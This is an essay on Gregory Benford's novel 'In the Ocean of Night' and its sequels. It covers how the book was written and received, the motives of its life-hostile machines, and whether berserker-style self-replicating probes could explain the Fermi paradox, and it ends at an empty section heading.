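# Gregory Benford's In the Ocean of Night and machine civilizations hostile to life

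## What happens in In the Ocean of Night, and how was it written?

*In the Ocean of Night* is a 1977 science fiction novel by the American physicist Gregory Benford. Its hero, the British astronaut Nigel Walmsley, encounters three alien spacecraft over about twenty years and learns that intelligent machines may dominate the galaxy after outliving the species that built them. Benford wrote five sequels, the last in 1995. In those books the machines are at war with organic life, his term for beings that evolved biologically, including humans. The series is called the Galactic Center Saga.

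Benford has been both a physicist and a science fiction writer. He joined the University of California, Irvine, in 1971 and was its Professor of Plasma Physics and Astrophysics from 1979 to 2006, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Benford, Gregory*. He published his first story in 1965, while he was a graduate student, and *In the Ocean of Night* was his fourth novel.

The Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is the conflict between arguments that alien civilizations should be common and the absence of any sign of them. The 1977 novel addresses it directly when an alien probe explains to Walmsley why the galaxy is so quiet. A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on to other stars. Going by SF Encyclopedia's outline of the series, self-replicating machines become a theme only in the sequel.

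### From magazine stories to novel

The book is a fix-up, the science fiction term for a novel assembled from previously published stories. Benford used four, which one reader lists in a review on Goodreads' *In the Ocean of Night* page. Science Fiction Awards Database's *Gregory Benford Titles* has award results for three of them.

| Story | First appearance | Award results |
|---|---|---|
| "In the Ocean of Night" | *Worlds of If*, May–June 1972 | 17th among novellas in the Locus poll |
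| "Icarus Descending" | *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*, April 1973 | none listed |
| "Threads of Time" | *Threads of Time*, an anthology that Robert Silverberg edited, 1974 | 12th among novellas in the Locus poll |
| "A Snark in the Night" | *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*, August 1977 | 2nd among novellas in the Locus poll; Hugo nomination |

Benford did a good deal of rewriting. According to the first edition's copyright page, as transcribed on Author Wars' *In the Ocean of Night* page, portions of the work first appeared in "substantially different versions". "A Snark in the Night" came out only two or three months before the book, so it was probably closer to a preview of the novel than a starting point for it.

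In a July 2003 introduction, reproduced on BingeBooks' *In the Ocean of Night* page, Benford wrote that he picked a British hero because he wanted an outsider in a space program that Americans usually ran. A sabbatical in Britain in 1976 had given him a feeling for the people. He took the hero's surname from a friend in graduate school, an astrophysicist who years later politely asked why. Benford had not planned a series, and he wrote that he would not have started if he had known the project would grow to a million words.

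The sources give different years of publication. Tor.com's author page, *gregory benford*, gives 1976. James Nicoll (2017), in *By the Light of That Ship in the Sky*, calls the book a 1978 fix-up, and Sauve, in *The Galactic Center Series, Gregory Benford*, also gives 1978. The earliest date, 1972, appears in the title of Cannonball Read's *In the Ocean of Night by Gregory Benford (1972)* (2017).

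Texas A&M University Libraries' entry for *In the ocean of night* lists the first edition as New York, Dial Press/James Wade, 1977. Only the month is uncertain. Telltale Books' *In the Ocean of Night* page gives October, while Author Wars takes its month from the November 1977 issue of the trade magazine *Locus*. The incorrect date of 1978 probably comes from later editions, since Sidgwick & Jackson published a British hardcover that year and the Dell paperback followed in August. The 1972 date belongs to the magazine story with the same title. The 1976 date matches none of these editions and is probably a mistake.

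A line from a modern copy of the book is also weak evidence for the wording of the 1977 original, because Benford later revised the text. The original opens in 1999 and closes in 2019, according to Adventures Fantastic's *In the Ocean of Night* review. The revised version opens in 2019, which moves the arrival of the alien probe to 2034. HBG Academic's *In the Ocean of Night* page lists a 448-page paperback that went on sale in February 2004, a few months after Benford wrote his introduction, and the blurb on FictionDB's *In the Ocean of Night* page advertises a "new, revised edition". Benford also changed more than the dates, since the opening chapter at BingeBooks looks back on the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The plot summary below uses the original dates.

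### Icarus

In 1999 the asteroid Icarus has suddenly begun to spout gas like a comet, and the jet has pushed it onto a collision course with India. NASA sends Walmsley and a second astronaut, Len, to find out whether anything solid remains inside the dust cloud and, if so, to destroy it with a fifty-megaton fusion bomb nicknamed the Egg. They find a dark lump of nickel-iron about a kilometer across. Walmsley discovers a cleft in its surface and persuades mission control to let him plant the bomb there, where it will do more damage.

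Inside the cleft he finds strips of metal in patterns no natural process could have made. Icarus is a derelict spaceship, a set of hollow shells with far less mass than its size suggested. The lower mass should make it less dangerous, but NASA still wants it gone at once, and the controllers tell him it would come down in the Indian Ocean and raise a huge tsunami. Walmsley decides they are lying and persuades Len. The two men hide the bomb and spend a week stripping the ship of whatever they can carry before blowing it up.

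The gamble succeeds in that nobody in India dies from the impact, but Walmsley loses his standing at NASA over it, and the artifacts yield little. He also does not foresee that the gamble will lead Icarus to send out a radio signal before the end. An alien probe within a few light-years picks up the signal and changes course for the solar system.

### The Snark

Fifteen years later Walmsley has a desk job at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the NASA center in California that runs robotic spacecraft. He lives with two women, Alexandria and Shirley. Alexandria is dying of lupus, which in Benford's future is caused by pollution. She has turned to the New Sons, a fast-growing new religion that Walmsley can't stand.

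Then the laboratory notices something near Jupiter that is repeating human radio broadcasts back. The staff nickname it the Snark. They track it down again near Venus, and Walmsley takes over the transmitter and sends his own message, which the Snark interprets as peaceful and answers. Walmsley has an implant that monitors Alexandria's condition, and through it the Snark also reaches the more elaborate devices in her body. She dies, and half an hour later she gets up because the Snark is operating her corpse to look at Earth. The New Sons take this for an act of God and lead her away.

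After a long exchange in which the Snark receives most of the information, the probe asks to visit Earth. The humans allow it only as far as lunar orbit. NASA sends Walmsley to meet it because he already knows the secret, and arms his ship with a nuclear missile in case the probe is a threat.

The Snark disables Walmsley's conventional weapons but does not harm him, and the two talk. It tells him, among other things, that machines outlast the organic species that make them. Walmsley's superiors order him to launch the missile, and when he refuses, they override his controls and launch it themselves. The Snark outruns the missile and leaves the solar system without shooting back. In Cannonball Read's account of the scene, Walmsley warns the Snark, and the Snark warns him that something is coming.

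### The wreck in Mare Marginis

NASA hushes up the launch, which gives Walmsley a way to blackmail the agency into posting him to the Moon. The Snark had beamed a transmission at Mare Marginis, a dark lava plain on the edge of the Moon's visible face, and he wants to know who was supposed to receive it.

Four years later he is living there when another astronaut, Nikka, crashes and finds an alien wreck. Parts of it still work, including a weapon for use against spacecraft and a computer that connects directly to the human nervous system. Walmsley and Nikka explore the ship and become lovers. By this time the New Sons have enough political influence to put their own people in positions of authority, and one of them, an administrator, fights with Nikka at the controls. The computer discharges something into Walmsley's mind, leaving him calmer and with a wider understanding. It then goes dead,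 and its builders remain a mystery. Benford switches to fragmentary, lyrical prose for much of this, which has lost many readers. A reviewer at Cannonball Read thought the story fell apart at this point.

In the forests of the American West, Walmsley's friend Mr. Ichino finds a band of Bigfoot who worship an alien gun. The characters work out from this that alien visitors once tampered with evolution on Earth and that humans are the experiment that succeeded.

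It is hard to believe that one man would be present for all three ships. Benford partly connects them, since the signal from Icarus brings the Snark, and the Snark's transmission points Walmsley to the Moon. Beyond that, the plot depends on Walmsley disobeying orders and still getting the next assignment.

### Reception

The novel was nominated for a Nebula and placed second for best science fiction novel in the Locus poll, both in the 1978 awards, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database. A Goodreads reviewer adds that the Nebula went to Frederik Pohl's *Gateway*.

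Critics have been cooler. Kirkus Reviews (1983) loved the sequel, *Across the Sea of Suns*, but in passing called its predecessor "rather unfocused and labored", without explaining why. Others have independently made similar complaints. One Goodreads reader finds that the domestic chapters after Icarus slow the story too much, and another points out that a novel made of four novellas has four finales. Sauve blames the decade as much as the structure. He considers the book a prime example of "seventies SF", with its ecological panic, three-way marriage and half-hearted attempt to join mysticism to hard science, and he notes drily that the sasquatch never reappears in the series.

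Other reviewers were kinder. The reviewer at Adventures Fantastic didn't connect with the novel in high school but reread it nearly thirty years later and thought it held up pretty well, mainly for the scientific mystery. In *Book Review* (2025), Recovering Hopper disliked Walmsley but enjoyed the three probes and gave the novel a solid B. Goodreads users roughly agree, with nearly three in five of about 3,700 ratings at four or five stars.

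The most serious criticism comes from Nicoll, who liked the book a lot as a teenager but, rereading it in 2017, was struck by how Benford's characters talk about South Asia. In the passages he quotes, millions of Indians have already died of famine, farmers have abandoned their crops to prepare for the afterlife, and people in the impact zone will not walk out of it. The speaker supposes that "It must be their religion or something". Nicoll traces the mood to Paul Ehrlich, the biologist whose warnings about overpopulation and mass starvation were widespread in the 1970s. He is also scathing about the week on Icarus, when two astronauts risk millions of South Asian lives for a chance to collect alien artifacts.

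Attributing the ugly lines to the characters only partly answers the criticism, even though Benford does make Walmsley's career suffer for the delay. Benford himself invented the famine and the collapse of the Indian government, and the people under the asteroid appear in these passages only as a number that Americans discuss over the radio.

Nicoll's smaller objection is that Benford did not foresee cheap computers, which is awkward for a book about thinking machines. In his future, computing power is so scarce that planners intend to borrow the spare capacity of human brains at peak hours, and the neural links for this matter to the plot. Some of the astronomy is dated too. In the 2003 introduction, Benford wrote that the scientific view of the galactic center had changed enormously while he worked on the series, and that parts of the first two books no longer represent current thinking.

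Even so, the novel still appears in histories of the genre. The Science Fiction Awards Database lists six guides and reference works that cite it, from James Gunn's *A Basic Science Fiction Library* in 1988 to Gary K. Wolfe's *How Great Science Fiction Works* in 2016. Wolfe mentions it in his lecture on evolution and deep time.

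## Why are the machines hostile to life?

The machines in the 1977 novel mostly aren't hostile. The Snark talks to Walmsley, dodges a nuclear missile and leaves. The war against organic life comes in the sequels, where Benford had to find reasons for it because the picture of the galaxy he gave the Snark doesn't obviously include any.

### The Snark's argument

What the Snark tells Walmsley near the Moon comes to this:

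1. Organic civilizations are inherently unstable. They flare up brilliantly and sooner or later kill themselves.
2. The autonomous machines they built outlive them and go on evolving.
3. Most of the lasting intelligence in the galaxy is therefore mechanical, which is why humans hear from nobody like themselves.
4. Even so, machines can't truly compete with organic minds, which have access to something that machines lack.

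In the passage on the quotation page *gregory benford*, the Snark says that living beings belong both to the ordinary universe of things and to a "universe of essences" that machines cannot enter. It attributes the difference to their origins. Humans are "a spontaneous product of the universe of things" and machines are not, which seems to give humans "windows". The only evidence it offers is that it found human broadcasts hard to monitor because they kept branching off and filling up with nuance.

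That sounds more like envy than menace. On the same page of the novel, the Snark says, "Disintegration of structure equals information loss." By that principle, a probe that travels between stars to collect information would have a reason to leave living things intact.

### How much hostility is in the 1977 book?

The publisher's blurb, which Goodreads reproduces, fits the plot badly. According to the blurb, the Snark's makers have hunted for other minds over billions of years because they want to wipe them out. In the novel, the Snark finds intelligent life and studies it at length, but annihilates nobody, even after coming under nuclear attack. The blurb uses the revised edition's dates, 2019 and 2034, so the publisher probably wrote it when there was a series about a machine war to sell.

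The threat in the blurb does have some basis in the novel, though. The Snark warns Walmsley that something is coming, and the wreck on the Moon carries a weapon against spacecraft. In *Horror Stories for Bright People*, a review of the first three books for *Reason* magazine, the science fiction writer Larry Niven thinks organic visitors "may have tried to protect the solar system" from the machines. He adds that equipment in the wreck will alert other machines that humans exist.

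Readers disagree about how much the novel makes of the machines' hostility. One Goodreads reviewer complains that their murderous purpose appears only at the very end, as Walmsley's offhand speculation, and suspects that Benford didn't know where the story was going until he wrote a sequel. Another concludes that machines regard organic beings as something to avoid or, if necessary, exterminate. Scholars and reference writers also differ slightly on when the cosmic struggle enters the series. In *Galactic Center Two*, a chapter of his 2014 book on Benford, George Slusser writes that Walmsley discovers the struggle by the end of the first novel and predicts that the machines will come. SF Encyclopedia credits the second novel with introducing it.

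Both can be right, because Walmsley predicts a war that nobody in the book fights. His prediction may also be unreliable, since an alien computer has by then discharged itself into his head.

In *Life At Galactic Center*, an essay that Author Wars dates to August 1995, Benford described the first novel as exploring the discovery that computer-based life seemed to dominate. Nicoll also thinks that Benford made the connection between the first two books and the later ones explicit only a few volumes into the series. This suggests that Benford left the machines' hostility unresolved in 1977 and returned to it later.

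### The war in the sequels

Benford returned to the subject in *Across the Sea of Suns* (1984). Walmsley is now aboard *Lancer*, a starship made from a hollowed-out asteroid with thousands of people inside, which follows a radio signal to a planet named Isis. Long ago, machines bombed the planet's cities flat and cracked open its crust. The survivors re-engineered their bodies to broadcast by radio without equipment, because a satellite orbiting Isis attacks advanced technology but ignores organs. The satellite is at least a million years old and is still there.

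Walmsley calls these satellites Watchers. According to Kirkus Reviews, one orbits every planet where life has arisen, and Earth escaped only because a friendly spaceship destroyed its Watcher a million years ago. That ship is the wreck in Mare Marginis. Benford left its builders a mystery in 1977, but here he has them take a side in the war.

With no Watcher at Earth, the machines attack indirectly. They kidnap ocean-dwelling aliens and drop them into Earth's seas, hoping that the aliens and humans will destroy each other. The young, called Swarmers, sink ships. The intelligent adults, called Skimmers, understand the trick and aren't hostile. A shipwrecked man named Warren painfully learns to communicate with them from a raft in the Pacific, but this doesn't prevent the superpowers, which suspect each other, from starting a nuclear war.

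*Lancer*'s crew meanwhile find a second Watcher, above a moon whose inhabitants live in an ocean under ten kilometers of ice. They attack it, and it retaliates, stranding them light-years from home. The 1984 text ends about there. Benford expanded the novel in 1987. In the later ending, as Niven describes it, Walmsley storms the Watcher with terrible loss of life and gains a ship that can reach the center of the galaxy.

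Niven also gives the clearest account of where the machines come from. They began as self-replicating artificial intelligences, and the organic species that built them then destroyed themselves. This is the Snark's story with self-replication added. The machines destroy organic civilizations wherever they find them, but the war never ends because life keeps arising somewhere else. The war is not between two solid camps, since machines and organics form alliances and switch sides.

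*Great Sky River* (1987) jumps tens of thousands of years ahead to Snowglade, a planet near the galactic center. The machines, which the humans call mechs, dislike wet worlds and have dried this one out. They have also destroyed the human cities. The last people live on the run in small tribes, wear powered armor, steal parts from the mechs and eat organic paste that the mechs make for their partly organic machines. Their dead survive as recorded personalities that the living carry in their heads. A hunting mech can prevent this through what the tribes call suredeath, in which it scans a victim's mind in one flash and destroys the nervous system.

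Still, most mechs don't care much about people. Niven observes that hunting them is a low priority and that the mech cities also raid each other. Brown (2018) writes in *Man Against Machine* that humans are like insignificant vermin to the mechs. In one episode, a cloud of tiny machines endangers the tribes only because the humans have wandered into a project to change the climate.

The exception is the Mantis, which pursues them relentlessly. It is a renegade from the mechs' collective consciousness, and nobody can kill it because it spreads its mind over several bodies. It also protects the settlement of a human leader named Hatchet, and in return his people raid other mechs for supplies it needs.

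The later novels follow the human Families as they flee the mechs toward a refuge at the center of the galaxy. Kirkus Reviews' review of the last novel, *Sailing Bright Eternity*, describes the refuge as a region of space-time so compressed that it resembles matter. The mechs' long-range plan is to outlast the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains, by turning themselves into plasmas of electrons and positrons. Human genes secretly hold computer codes that can destroy the mechs by giving them intense pleasure.

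Benford returned to the Mantis in "A Hunger for the Infinite", a 1999 novella set during the decline of humanity, which begins in 3600 AD. As the story opens, human pilots have reached the galaxy's center to destroy "something, anything, important to the Mechs", according to the summary in File 770's *Free Benford Audiobook*. West, in *The Galactic Center Companion by Gregory Benford*, admires the novella's attempt at the point of view of a machine that doesn't think linearly, as humans do. He also describes how the Mantis, here and in the novels, tries to understand organic beings by turning them into bizarre works of art while they are still alive.

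The Mantis's art is horrible, but it connects the end of the series to its beginning. The Snark told Walmsley that organic minds go somewhere machines can't, and the Mantis seems to be trying to follow them there.

### Mechs and berserkers

The hostility of Fred Saberhagen's berserkers is much easier to explain. He introduced them in "Fortress Ship", a story in the January 1963 issue of *If*. They are usually enormous spaceships controlled by an artificial intelligence, with enough firepower to destroy all life on a planet. They are relics of a war that ended long ago, and they kill because they were programmed to, without any grievance against life.

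WordDisk's *Berserker (novel series)* page describes "goodlife", traitors whom berserkers sometimes spare because they help destroy other living things. The Mantis's deal with Hatchet looks similar, except that the Mantis sends its humans against other machines.

In *Across the Sea of Suns*, Benford has his hero, Walmsley, reject a version of the berserker explanation. Most of *Lancer*'s crew believe that the Watchers are weapons left behind by organic species that killed themselves. Walmsley argues that a machine civilization is running them on purpose. His shipmates find this too speculative, but he turns out to be right.

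The SF Encyclopedia's *Berserkers* entry lists Benford's series among the descendants of Saberhagen's stories, along with David Brin's "Lungfish", Greg Bear's *The Forge of God* (1987) and Alastair Reynolds's novels about the Inhibitors, which began in 2000. Brown also includes Benford among the writers who took up the idea. Skulls in the Stars' *Fred Saberhagen’s Berserker* (2017) adds a video game example, the Reapers of *Mass Effect*, which are living starships that exterminate all intelligent organic life about every 50,000 years.

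The resemblance between Benford's machines and Saberhagen's berserkers doesn't prove that Benford borrowed from Saberhagen. Skulls in the Stars notes that people have often said the berserkers directly inspired the 1967 *Star Trek* episode "The Doomsday Machine", which features a planet-eating weapon, but that the episode's writer, Norman Spinrad, disputes it. Benford's machines also resemble the berserkers much more from the second book onward, since the Snark in the first book is very unlike a berserker.

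### Do the mechs have a good reason to kill?

If the Snark is right that organic civilizations destroy themselves, the machines only have to wait. A machine with billions of years ahead of it loses almost nothing by waiting out a few dangerous centuries. The first half of the Snark's argument appears as serious speculation in Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic*, which suggests that inorganic intelligence may overtake humans within a century or two and then persist for billions of years. The article ends with the friendly possibility that our descendants will join a galactic community.

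An unstable organic species might still do damage before it dies out. NASA fires a missile at the Snark, and the Watcher at Isis makes sense as a precaution against that kind of attack. Kirkus Reviews describes the Watchers' function as the extermination of organic life, but this one has left organic life in place for a very long time and prevents technology instead. So a machine could take "unstable" to mean "dangerous" and act before a species learned to travel between stars. That is a reason to disarm organic species, but a much weaker reason to kill them all.

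The sequel also weakens the Snark's first premise, that organic species destroy themselves. The crew of *Lancer* think the dead civilizations they see destroyed themselves, but Walmsley thinks machines killed them. If he is right, machines caused some of the deaths that seem to support the premise. Earth's nuclear war involves both causes, because humans launch the missiles but the machines provoke the conflict.

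Rivalry is a better motive. In Nicoll's reading, the machine cultures are long-lived but generally stagnant, while intelligent animals are short-lived but inventive enough to be a serious threat. The Snark's fourth step then becomes a reason to fight. Waiting is also unsafe, since one species out of many might survive its unstable period with its inventiveness intact. By *Sailing Bright Eternity*, humans look like that species. The series covers more than 36,000 years, by West's count, and at the end they still survive and carry a weapon that can kill mechs. That weapon is an excellent reason for the mechs to want the Bishops dead, but it can't explain why they bombed Isis.

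Rivalry could also be a reason to spare life, because a stagnant civilization that needs new ideas might do better to keep some inventors alive. The Mantis comes nearest to this, since it protects one group of humans and studies others, but it is a renegade and uses them to make sculpture rather than to gain new ideas.

A Goodreads reviewer, Charles Daney, suggests another motive, which he thinks the first book only hints at. He argues that evolution favors cooperation but also favors individuals who cheat when resources run short, so evolved species always carry a potential for violence. Machines that had avoided this kind of evolution might see biological life as a malignancy that threatens the peace of the galaxy. Daney hadn't read the sequels, which weaken his explanation. The Snark says that machines evolve too, and they clearly have the flaw they would be punishing in biological life.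 Mech cities raid each other, the Mantis has rebelled against its own kind, and Niven's machines change sides.

Competition for land explains most of what happens on Snowglade, including the mechs' indifference, because they want the planet dry and the humans need it wet. The mechs hardly need a theory about life to act as they do there. But competition doesn't explain why they would post guards over worlds they have no use for.

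John Cramer's review of the book in the Los Angeles Times, *If Homer Were to Write Science Fiction* (1987), treats the machines' strangeness as the point. Cramer praised Benford for showing that thinking of alien intelligence in human terms is a serious mistake, and quoted the hero's father: "Thing about aliens is, they're alien." This is a fair defense of the novel as a novel, but it makes the mechs' hostility impossible to dispute, since any gap in their motive can count as further proof of how alien they are.

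Nicoll has two complaints that are more fundamental than the question of motive. One is about the "vague mysticism" of the divide between machines and life. The "universe of essences" is hard to defend against this complaint because Benford gives the phrase no definite content. The Snark's trouble with human broadcasts shows only that one machine, new to the solar system, found humans hard to follow.

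Benford himself blurs the divide between machine and organism. In Slusser's reading, Walmsley learns in both of the first two books that the boundary isn't clear-cut in evolutionary terms. The natives of Isis have silicon and transistors for nerves. Niven calls the Bishops "half mech", and some mechs need organic food. This blurring fits a war full of shifting alliances, but it is much harder to reconcile with machines that destroy organic civilizations on principle, because by the third book it isn't obvious who would count as organic.

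Nicoll also complains that Benford failed to foresee how fast computers would improve. The same assumption that makes computing power scarce on Benford's future Earth shapes his galaxy, where machines survive for ages without getting much better. Without it, he would have had little reason to make his machines stagnant. The rivalry depends on that stagnation, because machines that kept improving would have had less to fear from clever animals. Nicoll admits that he would have complained just as much if Benford had been an early believer in the Singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will far outstrip our own.

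## Could such machines explain why we see no aliens?

Benford's series gives two answers to the Fermi paradox. In the 1977 novel, the Snark says that organic civilizations kill themselves and leave their machines behind. In the sequels, machines destroy the organic civilizations. The sequels' answer better explains why we see no aliens, though it also has serious problems.

### How fast could probes cross the galaxy?

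Both answers depend on how easily machines can travel between stars. The galaxy's disk is about 100,000 light-years across, so a probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cross it in a million years, about a ten-thousandth of the galaxy's age.

The astrophysicist Michael Hart made the argument famous in 1975. He calculated that a civilization with probes of that speed could send them throughout the galaxy in 650,000 to two million years, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). The physicist Frank Tipler then added self-replication, which saves the makers from supplying the material for a whole fleet, as Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* explains.

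Estimates that allow for stops along the way are longer. Tipler's figure was under 300 million years, according to Universe Today. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, a review of the proposed solutions, gives one million to 100 million years. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and Ćirković cites calculations that the galaxy's Earth-like planets are typically almost two billion years older. Even the slow estimates leave plenty of time for another civilization to have reached Earth already.

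Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, points out that a single species could reach every star by building one self-replicating probe. Any explanation for why we see no aliens must therefore cover every civilization.

### If civilizations kill themselves

The Snark's answer explains the silence only if every civilization dies in a nuclear war, and soon. That is a problem because nothing connects the politics of one planet with the politics of another. Ćirković calls such explanations "exclusive", because they need many separate causes to produce the same result. He adds that humans have now lived with nuclear weapons for decades, which is weak evidence that self-destruction isn't automatic.

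The surviving machines in Benford's novel explain why humans hear from no other living civilizations, but not why they hear from no machines. If everyone died and left nothing behind, the galaxy would be quiet. But ancient machines like the Snark, still travelling through it, should be as easy to notice as ancient aliens.

In the novel, the Snark comes only because of the signal from Icarus, so perhaps the machines are thinly spread and don't broadcast. That is believable for one probe, but it would explain the silence only if it were true of every machine civilization for billions of years, which is harder to believe.

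One possible explanation is that the machines break down. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that with finite resources and finite lifespans, the best probe design always leads to an "error catastrophe", in which copying mistakes pile up until the probes fail. Each civilization would then have a small sphere of probes around it, and we would see probes only if we lived inside one of these spheres. This contradicts the Snark, who says that machines last and keep evolving.

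In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) extrapolates falling birth rates to a human population of about ten million by the mid-2500s, followed by extinction. He thinks alien species would die out the same way, and that their machines would remain tools and shut down once nobody was left to use them. He also argues that machines will not become conscious, because otherwise we would see them colonizing the universe.

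That conclusion doesn't follow. A self-replicating probe has to navigate, mine and build, but it could do all of this without being conscious, so a tool that somebody left running would be enough. Dougan's forecast also needs one demographic trend to continue for centuries on Earth and then to apply to every intelligent species in the galaxy.

The closest modern argument to the Snark's is Michael Garrett's proposal that artificial intelligence destroys or destabilizes civilizations before they can settle more than one planet. Ivliev (2026) summarizes it alongside other recent work on AI and the Fermi paradox in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. Garrett's proposal gives a common cause for the deaths of civilizations, which the Snark never does. But if the AI outlives its makers, we still need to explain why we don't see it.

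### If the machines do the killing

In the sequels, hostile machines alone are enough to explain why we see no aliens. Scientists call this idea the berserker hypothesis or the deadly probes hypothesis. Its best-known statement comes from David Brin, an astrophysicist and science fiction writer. *The Great Silence* (Brin, 1983) starts from the premise that spacefaring species "or their machine surrogates" should be all over the galaxy by now.

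In a passage quoted by Universe Today, Brin supposes that many civilizations send out friendly self-replicating probes, but that one in a hundred, or one in ten thousand, is paranoid. It adds bombs to its probes and orders them to home in on any unfamiliar source of radio waves. "It need only happen once", Brin writes, because the probes copy themselves and the result is then permanent. In this scenario, nobody has settled Earth or is broadcasting because the probes kill every species soon after it discovers radio.

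Ćirković reports that Brin considered this one of only two non-exclusive hypotheses that fit the observations. He adds that the killer machines could also have arisen by accident, if a harmless probe made a copying error and passed it on. Even so, he slightly prefers another catastrophic explanation, in which gamma-ray bursts repeatedly set back life across the galaxy, because astronomers have some idea of how those bursts work.

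The threat of attack might be enough to keep civilizations silent, without much killing. In *low profile*, a 1996 mailing-list post, the economist Robin Hanson discusses the possibility that the galaxy is full of life playing dead to avoid retribution. He names Brin, Benford and Greg Bear among the science fiction authors who like the idea.

### Was Brin describing Benford's machines?

Brin knew of Benford's version. In *Xenology*, his 1983 article in the magazine *Analog*, he introduces deadly probes with Saberhagen's berserkers, which he treats as something a civilization let loose by accident. He then writes, "Gregory Benford's variant on the idea is hardly more optimistic," and describes a paranoid species that wants no competition and sends out self-replicating probes to bomb any new source of radio traffic.

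The passages that Universe Today quotes from the scholarly paper don't mention either novelist, and neither does *The 'Great Silence'*, a lecturer's digest of the paper. So the magazine article is better evidence that Brin connected Benford with the hypothesis.

The paranoid species isn't a very good summary of Benford, if it is meant as one. Brin's probes carry out the orders of the species that built them, while Benford's machines have outlived their builders and fight for reasons of their own. Walmsley's shipmates got this wrong about the Watchers. The 1977 novel fits even less well, because although the Snark homes in on a radio signal, the humans are the ones who use a nuclear weapon when it arrives.

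Later writers have blurred the novels together in a different way. Universe Today says that Benford's mechs were created by a now-extinct species and that the galaxy is silent because they annihilate all advanced life they find. It is right about the extinct makers, whom Brin leaves out. But it summarizes the whole saga at once, so a reader would expect the machines in the first book to be killers too. It also presents extermination as following directly from the mechs' view that organic life is unstable, a step the Snark doesn't take. Ćirković likewise lists Benford's work of 1977 and 1983, presumably the first two novels, as fiction about deadly probes, though only the later one fits that description.

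### Why hasn't a probe reached Earth?

Humans have been broadcasting for about a century and are still alive. Whether this counts against the berserker hypothesis depends on how far away the nearest probe is.

If a probe is 8 light-years away and flies at a tenth of the speed of light, our first broadcasts take 8 years to reach it and the probe takes 80 years to reach us, so it arrives 88 years after those broadcasts. If it starts 50 light-years away, it arrives after 550 years, 50 for the signal and 500 for the flight. At this speed, the delay is 11 years for each light-year of distance.

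In *Xenology*, Brin remarks that it is too late to call back *I Love Lucy*, a television comedy that began in 1951. If broadcasts from then were the first that a probe could detect, only a probe within about 7 light-years could have arrived by now. The probes also have to strike before a species spreads to other stars, which limits how far away the nearest one can be. Brin thinks humans may be launching starships within a few centuries. If that means 500 years, the nearest probe has to be within about 45 light-years.

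Our survival is compatible with the hypothesis if the nearest probe is between 7 and 45 light-years away, which is a fairly wide range. Ivliev counts about 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years, which would put roughly 900 within 45. The machines could therefore police the galaxy with one probe for every several hundred stars.

It is hard to explain why self-replicating machines would leave such large gaps. Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined the hypothesis in *Hunters in the dark* (2013), a poster for a Royal Astronomical Society meeting. They used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It suits the problem because whether a civilization should broadcast, hide or attack depends on what it expects the others to do. Hanson had suggested simulating the same question with game theory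 in his 1996 post.

According to Universe Today, Sandberg and Armstrong found that even slowly replicating probes would have spread far enough by now to meet and annihilate humanity. The reported result depends on how fast the probes spread and hardly at all on their strategy. It counts most against the existence of probes that search the galaxy for life, since they would have had billions of years to find Earth. Probes that wait for radio signals are harder to rule out, but they would have to be sparse.

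If there were a berserker probe near every star, hardly any species would get to broadcast for a century before the bombs arrived. Our having done so is some evidence that probes are not that common. The fact that only survivors can wonder about berserkers only partly weakens this evidence.

Benford's Watchers make human survival even harder to explain. A Watcher already in orbit could attack without delay, so humans should never have got as far as developing radio. In the novel, humans survive because a friendly ship destroyed Earth's Watcher, but as an answer to the Fermi paradox, this relies on a special exception for Earth.

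Universe Today also objects that if killer robots were everywhere, we should see them. Astronomers would surely notice machines taking planets apart within a few thousand light-years. This objection works against machines that build on a huge scale, but it is much weaker against a small probe that sits in the dark and listens.

### Would the probes destroy each other?

Perhaps we don't see the machines because they consume one another. A probe needs raw material to copy itself, and other probes contain parts that are already refined. If a copying error stopped some probes from recognizing related ones, they might start dismantling the others for material and reduce their numbers.

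Forgan tested this with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for foxes and rabbits. He placed 500 stars in the part of the galaxy thought most suitable for life, linked neighboring stars into a network and let probes travel along the links. Leaving out the travel, the equations at each star are:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = b_R R\left(1-\frac{R}{K}\right) - d_R R P$$

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = b_P R P - d_P P$$

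Here $R$ is the number of prey probes, $P$ is the number of predators, and $K$ is the number of prey that local resources can support. The $b$ and $d$ terms set how fast each kind multiplies and dies. When prey become more numerous, predators multiply and reduce the number of prey. The predators then starve, and the prey recover.

The two populations usually rise and fall for a while, then settle with the number of prey, $R$, at $d_P/b_P$, because with fewer prey than that the predators die faster than they multiply. With the values Forgan uses for a single star, this gives about 1,000 prey and 430 predators, where the star could have supported 20,000 prey. The predators have removed 95% of the prey, but more than a thousand probes remain around the star.

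Forgan also varied the resources, the prey's growth rate and the traffic between stars. In some runs the populations kept oscillating, and one run with very little traffic took 200 to 400 million years to settle, but large numbers of prey survived. He told Universe Today that this held however "hungry" he made the predators. Nobody knows how fast alien probes would multiply, so the exact numbers matter less than the general result that predators that depend on prey can't easily wipe them out.

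In *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022), Chen, Ni and Ong argue that Forgan's predatory probes are too much like animal predators, which starve without prey. A predatory probe could presumably still mine an asteroid. Adding this second source of food to the model completely changed the result. The predators drive the original probes to extinction and then multiply just as fast as the originals would have, so the galaxy ends up with about as many probes.

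Wiley (2011) also describes a geometrical problem in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, picturing the original probes as spreading outward from their home world in a growing disk. A mutant predator appears somewhere inside that disk and starts a second one, which is smaller because it began later. Since the predators also have to stop and copy themselves, they never catch up with the front in every direction.

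All three papers are evidence against the idea that we see no probes because predator probes destroy them. They don't test whether probes could exterminate civilizations, because the predators they model attack other probes. Universe Today cites Forgan's result as a difficulty for berserkers, but it only counts against the idea that berserkers remove the evidence of their own existence. Benford's mech cities raid each other constantly, but according to these models the raids wouldn't make the mechs any harder to find.

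### What if the machines aren't interested in us?

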